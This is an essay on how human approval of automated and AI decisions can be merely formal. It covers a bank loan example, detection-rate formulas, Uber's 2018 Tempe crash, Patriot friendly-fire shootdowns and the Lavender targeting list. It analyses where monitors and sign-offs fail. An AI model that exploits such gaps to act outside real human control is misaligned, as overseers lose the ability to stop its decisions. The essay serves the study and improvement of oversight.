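# Performative consent in AI-mediated decisions: when a human signs off but cannot change the outcome

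## What makes an approval or a refusal effective

Consent is performative when a person's approval is recorded but their refusal would not have changed the outcome. Banks, insurers, police forces and armies have people sign off on decisions proposed by software, and software companies ask users to approve what a program is about to do. These approvals are meant to let someone stop a bad decision. In some of these arrangements nobody can, or realistically will, but the paperwork looks the same as it does in the others.

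In a hypothetical case, a bank's software scores a loan application at 9:00, rejects it and emails the applicant a rejection letter. At 9:40 a loan officer opens the file, reads the software's reasons and clicks "confirm". The bank's log now shows a human decision, with the officer's name and the time. Clicking "disagree" would have changed the log entry but not the letter the applicant had already been sent.

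The officer gave a formal approval, which is a recorded yes, signature or click by a person, whether or not it could have changed anything. The officer lacked an effective refusal, which is a no that the person can give in time and that changes what happens. A refusal is in time if it comes before the point of no return, the moment after which no human answer can change the outcome. In this case, that was 9:00. The approval window runs from the moment someone asks or warns the person until the point of no return. Nobody asked or warned the officer until 9:40, so the window was minus forty minutes.

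A refusal can be effective for one outcome and not for another. If the bank reopens every file marked "disagree", a loan officer who marks a file that way can't stop the rejection letter but can still get the applicant her loan.

### Whose yes it is

The loan officer is an operator, someone who signs off on what the software does to somebody else. The applicant is the affected person, and she may have consented too, for example by ticking a box that allows the bank to score her by software. If the bank ran the score before she reached the box, her consent was as ineffective as the officer's approval.

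An operator's refusal is a check on quality, so it is useful when the proposal is wrong and otherwise a nuisance. An applicant's refusal needs no such justification. Preferring not to be scored by software is reason enough, and her refusal is effective if the scoring then doesn't happen. She can still be penalized for refusing. If the bank responds by closing her application, it has respected her refusal, but an applicant who needs the money will probably consent to avoid that outcome.

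### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

Some operators must approve each decision before the system acts, which is known as "human in the loop". Others watch a system that runs by itself and may step in, which is often called "human on the loop". Instead of using the loop metaphor, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask what the person's contribution causes. If the person must approve, the process yields no decision without them, whereas a process they monitor yields its decision anyway, though they can prevent or change it.

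In practice, a gate and a switch differ in their default action, which is what the system does if the person says nothing. A gate holds every decision until the person responds, so an operator who falls ill leaves a pile of undecided files, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. A switch lets every decision through unless the person intervenes, so there may be no sign that an operator was ill or swamped.

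The gate is therefore probably the safer design in many cases, but an operator who approves every file without reading it lets through everything a sleeping monitor would. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than someone who has to approve every decision and rubber-stamps them all. They also defend the monitor who watches closely but never intervenes, because that person would have stopped a defective decision if there had been one. On their account, much of oversight consists in this readiness to step in. The argument seems right, but it has the awkward consequence that an attentive monitor and an absent one can leave identical records as long as nothing goes wrong.

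The same person can have different kinds of control over different decisions a system makes. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency, it brakes faster than any driver could intervene, so the driver can only adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand.

The loan officer's click was not needed to send the letter and could not have stopped it, so the officer was neither a gate nor a switch. If someone at the bank read the log every month and retuned the software where officers disagreed, a "disagree" would help later applicants. Baum and Laux call this kind of monitoring asynchronous. It corrects the process but does not change the individual decision.

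### The Sheridan-Verplank scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) uses a ten-level scale to describe how a human and a computer share decisions in controlling remote undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the levels in a wording from 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

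Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from doing nothing to going ahead. Baum and Laux reasonably object that the scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, even though the person's role has changed from approving an action to being able to stop it. At level 7, the computer acts first and then informs the human. The hypothetical bank's system ran at level 7 behind a screen that looked like level 5, and only the time stamps reveal the difference.

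Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reads the scale as mostly describing who has the authority to make the final decision. Shneiderman objects that its single dimension suggests more automation must reduce human control, when surgical robots can give a surgeon finer control. He also quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The levels work as names for default actions, but they are a poor measure of how much say a person has. A level 6 system that leaves a full day for the veto gives its operator more say than a level 5 system that gives someone four hundred files to review in a morning.

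### How much a review prevents

Two numbers do better. The effect of refusal is how much less likely the outcome is when the person refuses than when the person approves, all else equal:

effect of refusal = P(outcome given approval) − P(outcome given refusal)

The effect of an answer is the probability that the action goes ahead after a yes minus the probability that it goes ahead after a no. An effect of 1 means the action always goes ahead after a yes and never after a no. The loan officer's letter is certain to go out after either answer, so the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and the officer's answer makes no difference.

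To tell whether an officer's answer has any effect, we have to compare a yes and a no on the same file, with all else equal. Suppose officers disagree mainly with files that a second department would have blocked anyway. Few letters would then follow a "disagree", and the bank's records would make the button look effective even if it had never stopped anything.

The other number describes the reviewer. The detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses:

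detection rate = P(refusal given a wrong case)

Now suppose that every approved action goes ahead, and write *d* for the detection rate and *e* for the effect of refusal. Of all the wrong proposals, a share 1 − *d* gets approval and goes ahead. The remaining share *d* meets a refusal, and of those a fraction 1 − *e* goes ahead regardless. The share of wrong outcomes that still happen is therefore

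(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *de*

and the share prevented is *d* × *e*.

Suppose the software writes 1,000 letters and 100 of them are wrong. The officer refuses 60 of the 100, and the mail room holds back half of those. The review stops 30 wrong letters (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), and 70 go out. If the officer refused all 100, the same mail room would still send 50. If the officer approves everything, or the refuse button does nothing, all 100 go out and the review gives no protection, however well the other part works.

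Multiplying the two rates works only if *e* describes the wrong cases that the reviewer actually refuses. If refusals take effect only on small loans while officers spot errors mainly in large ones, the product of the two averages will overstate how many errors the review stops. An officer who refuses everything has a detection rate of 1, so evaluating the review also requires counting the sound proposals it blocks. Evaluators must also find out which proposals were wrong, which usually takes a deliberate test.

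### Three kinds of failure

A review can be ineffective because refusing doesn't change the outcome. The loan officer has this problem, which also takes less obvious forms, such as a veto sent to an inbox nobody reads, or software that sends the same proposal to one officer after another until someone approves it. Training or courage on the officer's part cannot make the refusal effective in these cases.

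In other cases, a refusal would change the outcome, but the person lacks the time or information to decide whether to refuse. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes outsourced workers who reviewed flagged posts for Facebook and typically had a few seconds for each. A loan officer who sees only a score cannot tell whether it is right, however much time they have. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review of AI systems in general can formally remain in place while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it.

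A person may also be able to refuse but be steered or deterred from doing so. Wagner's example is border police who use software to select passengers from booking records and social media data. In theory, an officer may ignore a selection. Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because even a fruitless search helps the police check the software's predictions. This is an informed guess, based on conversations with people who know the practice. More ordinary deterrents could include a "disagree" button that opens a two-page form, or a manager who asks about every disagreement but never about a confirmation.

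Leaving lucky refusals aside, the detection rate is the chance that the reviewer notices an error multiplied by the chance that they refuse once they have noticed it. Lack of time and missing information lower the first chance, and pressure, such as fear of the manager, lowers the second. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it, mostly lowers the first. An officer who notices eight wrong files in ten but dares to refuse only a quarter of those has a detection rate of 0.2. Training that officer to notice every error would raise the rate to 0.25, while removing the two-page form might raise it much more.

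The outcome is strictly fixed only when the refusal is disconnected, because the same thing then happens whatever the person says. A rushed or frightened reviewer could still change the outcome by answering differently, and occasionally one will. But if every reviewer in that position approves, the outcome is just as fixed in practice, and the applicant gains nothing from the possibility of a different answer.

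A veto can be connected to the outcome and still be unusable if the time allowed is too short. Cummings puts the lag between nerve and muscle at about half a second in every human, so no person can use a veto window shorter than that.

### Quasi-automation, and formal and real authority

Wagner calls a system quasi-automated when it is essentially automated and includes a human only as a rubber stamp. He worries that legal safeguards for fully automated decisions can stop applying once any human takes part, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person who has no real say.

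In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss who knows less than a subordinate will often approve what the subordinate proposes, keeping formal authority while the subordinate has real authority. This is sensible if the two want roughly the same things. A reviewer who defers to good software may be in the same position, so a string of approvals is weak evidence of negligence.

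Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation from outside. Most concern whether a person can form a refusal: their time, qualifications, support and access to information, and how far they must adapt to the system. Liability differs from the others. Wagner reads a heavy legal burden on the operator as a sign that the organisation keeps the operator to take the blame, which is evidence of the organisation's motive but little evidence of whether a refusal would work.

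His last criterion is that the reviewer has authority to change the decision and uses it regularly. He argues that an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine very probably has too little agency. He is in effect judging the review by its override rate, the share of all machine recommendations that reviewers change, right or wrong. Suppose two loan officers each change 2 percent of the recommendations they see, and only ever change wrong ones. One uses software that errs 2 percent of the time, and catches every error. The other uses software that errs 20 percent of the time, and catches a tenth of the errors. Their override rates are the same, so telling them apart requires knowing how often the software is wrong.

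## Tempe, 2018: a warning that came too late to act on

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and step in if needed. Unlike the hypothetical loan officer, the operator had working controls and could have taken over at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a red knob on the console. But the only alert sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

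### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from video of the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the times and speeds below. Most of the distances are estimates worked out from those speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | Event |
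|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | 115 m | Operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | 107 m | Radar picks up the woman; software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | 100 m | Label changes to "other"; software predicts she will stay put |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | 80 to 52 m | Label switches between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | 50 m | Label changes to bicycle |
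| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | 28 m | Label returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | 22 m | Label returns to bicycle, fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | 43 mph | 18 m | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | 3.5 m | Alert sounds; software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | 0.3 m | Operator steers left |

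The sensors detected the woman early, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, and it discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

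### Why the car held back

Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, into the car's response to emergencies. These were situations where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the pause began.

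After the one-second wait, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Together these rules left little chance of hard braking in a real emergency, because a collision the car couldn't prevent within its limits at first would normally be even harder to prevent a second later, unless the other party had moved or the operator had acted.

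Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. By leaving emergencies to the operator, Uber could avoid false alarms and still, on paper, have emergency braking.

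The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

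### Twenty-two metres

When the software registered the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second and had about 22 metres to go. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from that speed in about 21 metres. Full braking at that instant would therefore have stopped the car just in time.

No driver could have stopped the car in time. One who needed a second to react would have had about 3.5 metres left, and full braking over that distance would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 36. Uber's software could not have stopped the car either, even without the pause. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, which meant a stopping distance of about 27 metres, and a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force.

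The NTSB says a driver had to start braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That figure appears to be the time the car takes to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time, so the last moment to brake was closer to 1.1 seconds before impact. On either figure, the alert came too late for the driver to stop the car, so the approval window was negative. Swerving, or slowing enough to let the woman get clear, might have worked slightly later, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than half the nerve-to-muscle delay that Cummings gives for any human.

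### How long people take to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from an alert or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and five used real cars. The mean takeover times for each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The analysis gives no overall median, but in the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12 percent above the median, which suggests a typical median of around 2.4 seconds.

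Drivers respond faster in urgent situations. Their response time averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent conditions, such as when a collision was eight seconds away or less. When drivers were holding a device, it averaged 3.61 seconds across all conditions. In studies that compared having an alert with having none, alerts shortened the response by an average of 0.58 seconds.

Drivers can be very slow to resume control when they are under no time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the car until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Some of that time was probably spent finishing what they were reading,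 so the upper figure is likely longer than drivers need.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review, covers 100 articles on cars that let drivers do something else until the car signals them to take over. It also cites 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Real takeovers can therefore be quicker than the simulator average, but the spread matters more for design than the mean, because a minority of drivers take much longer than average. Experiments often give drivers seven seconds' notice, and the studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues add that too much notice can also do harm, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

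A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. This is a correlation, and dangerous situations may well cause both the fast takeovers and the crashes.

About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded because the software was disengaging, and the Tempe operator took manual control three seconds later. Before the crash itself, she had only 0.2 seconds of warning. She had already looked up on her own and began to steer about one second after doing so, faster than the average driver in the urgent experiments.

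### What an attentive operator could have done

The operator did not need the alert to intervene. Her job was to watch the road and take over when she saw danger, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Instead, she streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the last time for about five seconds.

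Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the street lights lit the woman's path well enough for her to be seen, although the car's dash camera footage makes the road look almost black and shows her only two seconds before impact. A police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a stand-in from 194 metres.

The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Its estimate starts where the car came out of the curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact, because drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their lane.

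This seems right, but the margin was thin. An operator who noticed the woman 3.9 seconds before impact and took the 2.25 seconds typical of experiments on urgent situations would have started braking with 1.65 seconds left. Adding 0.58 seconds for the missing alert reduces that to about 1.1 seconds, the last moment at which full braking could stop the car. An operator with a foot already over the pedal should react faster than those averages, since the participants in the experiments had their feet off the pedals. But Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An operator who sees a pedestrian 74 metres ahead, and whose car normally brakes for people, has to wait to see whether it will brake this time. The NTSB's estimate does not appear to include that wait.

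The operator therefore had a short time in which she could have changed the outcome by acting on what she saw, but the car's warning came too late for her to do so. Uber's design depended on her watching the road, because the car relied on her when its own perception or braking fell short. Uber did little to make sure she was looking. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Managers seldom reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

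Uber should have known from those 18 cases that the person it relied on for emergency braking was sometimes not watching. The NTSB says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB determines the causes of crashes but does not assign fault. It found that the probable cause of this crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

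Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The state charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

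The description only partly fits Tempe. The operator could have prevented the crash by doing her job, but she chose to watch television, so she bears some of the blame. But Uber chose to suppress the braking, withhold the alert, switch off Volvo's system and put only one person in the car, and none of those choices led to a prosecution. The car would have behaved the same way if she had been looking at the tablet on which Uber required her to log unusual events.

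Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on, removed action suppression, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. The software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the original crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the time of impact and avoided the collision.

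Uber also reported that dropping action suppression had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop, where a car has less need to react to distant objects. We can't tell from this whether the engineers' original worry was justified at 45 mph.

### Late handovers in newer cars

Many cars on sale today have Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers of these cars often intervene without a request from the system, so it times their actions from the moment the system disengages.

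Drivers who do wait for a takeover request may never get one. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in situations recreated from real crashes. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run. On bends taken too fast, lane-departure warnings came between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and the lane-keeping function switched off as the warning sounded. At 60 km/h neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box.

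One of the crashes behind these tests happened on a motorway ramp in October 2022. The car's automatic steering cut out 2.4 seconds before impact and the rest of the system 1.75 seconds before, with no warning. The driver reacted with 0.75 seconds left, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. Li and colleagues recommend at least 4.12 seconds' notice when a car needs the driver to brake. This is the sum of the 2.72-second average and the 1.40 seconds that their experienced test drivers left themselves before a collision. Because this minimum is based on an average, it will be too short for many drivers.

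In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in eastern China at a roadworks site where barriers had closed its lane, killing all three people on board. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h. Fortune (2025) reported that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. Global Times, citing the company's log, reported that the obstacle warning came two to four seconds before the collision. The driver took over within a second, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, and the car was still doing 97 km/h when it hit a barrier.

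At that speed, a driver who took one second to react and then braked as hard as the Tempe car could would need roughly 90 metres to stop. The car would cover about 64 metres in two seconds and nearly 130 in four, so a warning at the short end of the company's range would certainly have come too late to stop the car, while one at the long end might have been enough.

The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving Fords with BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system. The data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system in the moments before either impact. The safety issues included alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of the driver-monitoring system. The NTSB has since called for performance standards for partial automation and for driver monitoring that better detects distraction.

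## Patriot missiles and Lavender: seconds to stop or approve an attack

The operator in Tempe was warned too late to change the outcome. Soldiers who supervise weapons software are usually warned earlier, but they often have only a minute or a few seconds to act. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless somebody stops it. Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence officers say they used to choose bombing targets in Gaza, listed names that an officer had to approve before a strike.

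### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches symbols for the objects the radar tracks. One officer decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the crew must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. In both modes, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

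| Operator's action | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, launchers ready | Nothing fires | A launcher fires |
| Authorises the engagement | A launcher fires | Not needed |
| Halts the engagement before launch | Nothing fires | Nothing fires |
| Keeps launchers on standby | Nothing fires | Nothing fires |
| Brings launchers from standby to ready | Nothing fires until authorised | First available launcher fires |
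| Terminates after launch | Missile aborts | Missile aborts |

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to carry out each step of an engagement by hand. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-none and gives operators few opportunities to influence it.

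### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

The symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely through a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring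 battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the software's classification of the aircraft to its destruction, which may include the crew's checks and the missile's flight. Either way, the crew had far longer than the Tempe operator had after her alert. A refusal would probably have worked, because the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they thought a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

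US investigators found no negligence by the crew, who had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests that a person gave the final command. It also describes the battery as operating autonomously, by which it means cut off from headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Both descriptions could be right if crews left ballistic missiles to the automatic mode and fired at anti-radiation missiles manually. In that case, requiring a person to approve the launch did not save the Tornado, because that person believed what the screen showed.

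### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Hawley reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode and pick targets, but no launcher would fire until someone switched it to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot, and in principle this procedure provided it.

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track over Iraq. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries under his command to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor instead hit and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

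Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush, and therefore approved the shot without meaning to. Unlike the bank's loan officer, who believed a click mattered when it did nothing, the director believed his order was a preliminary step when it was the whole decision. Under the standby arrangement, any second look had to come before the order, and the order's wording hid this.

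Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, later described the scene in *Blue On Blue* (2004), relying on unnamed sources. In his account, the screens showed a missile heading for the battery itself, and several batteries appeared to be tracking it. Pressing a tab on the console would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

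About 100 miles to the south, another battery's crew saw the symbol for a second F/A-18 change to a missile on their screen. The officers had more time, and they waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch, so the jet survived. The next day, the crew that had shot down the first F/A-18 saw fifteen supposed missiles at once and held fire because their commanders no longer trusted the software. The battalion's data recorders were broken, so nobody can check these accounts against a log. If the accounts are right, crews with the same equipment could refuse a false target when they had enough time or already distrusted the software.

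*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that even experienced Patriot operators would have had too little time and information to reduce the risk much. It places more weight on how the Army bought and tested the system. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught operators about it.

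An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and did not. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Investigators also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. That finding weakens Hawley's general defence of the crews. He is probably right about the abort, since Riggs's sources say only a few seconds passed between the launch and the screens showing a destroyed target.

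### Rare mistakes among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that US batteries fired on 11 targets in all, two of which were friendly. Patriot therefore shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 flights, but 18 percent of the US batteries' engagements were against friendly targets.

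Both figures describe the same performance, but the 18 percent is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to fire. Software can classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its recommendations to fire, because real targets are rare. Crews who had learned to trust the software without question were not prepared for these errors.

Hawley's 2007 report attributes much of the problem to training that drilled routines instead of judgement. In *Patriot Wars* he adds that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

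### Lavender: about twenty seconds a name

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into how Israel's army chose people to bomb in Gaza. It draws on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting. The publications shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which gave a second newsroom access to the testimony but added no independent witnesses.

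The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high enough scores went on a list of possible targets, which included suspected low-ranking members. Moving the threshold changed the length of the list, which held up to 37,000 names, according to *Lavender*.

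Before relying on the list, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the machine's choices without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had made those choices. The officers said everyone involved knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Some of the wrong names belonged to police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, or to people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

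The figure of twenty seconds comes from one officer, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an extract from the investigation. The officer described spending about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Because the armed groups' fighters were men, this check could catch women listed by mistake, but no other kind of error.

The detection rate of such a check is simply the share of wrong names that belong to women. Suppose that share was a tenth and every refusal took effect. On a list of 37,000 names with 3,700 errors, the officers would have removed 370 and left 3,330. One person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. (These numbers describe the list, and not everyone on it became the target of a strike.)

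Two minutes per name would hardly have helped if the officer still checked only the person's sex. To notice that a name belonged to a civil defence worker, the officer needed the underlying intelligence and a reason to read it. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, one idea behind the programme was to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence about possible targets. Reading the file behind every name would have restored much of that bottleneck.

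A mistaken approval could also kill people who were not on the list. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a separate system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked listed people so that the army could strike them when they were at home with their families.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two sides disagree about what the software did, but they may disagree less about the rules, because an army can require an independent examination in writing while its officers spend twenty seconds on it. Outsiders would need the review logs and the files that officers opened to know how often reviews were that brief.

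### Sharkey's levels and Cummings's experiment

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would reject both arrangements. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts research on supervisory control, the field that produced the Sheridan-Verplank scale, into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
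2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement.

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal. He would accept level 2 if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and he considers the other three unacceptable. Lavender, as the officers describe it, ended in level 3 approvals, and Patriot's automatic mode is level 4.

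Sharkey's evidence against level 3 comes from Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising GPS-guided Tomahawk missiles in flight and allocating them to targets. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who worked by approving recommendations were significantly less accurate. Sharkey gives no figure for the drop, and a controlled task with Tomahawks differs considerably from an officer reading names. Still, the result shows why having to click "approve" is a weak safeguard, since the operators could have refused but the recommendation made them less likely to notice that they should.

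Sharkey explains this by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slower deliberation. People thinking fast settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene, look for evidence that confirms it, and overlook whatever is missing. Stress or hurry makes fast thinking harder to override. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and got no friendly reply, which together made a convincing story, and nothing on their screen pointed to a broken transponder.

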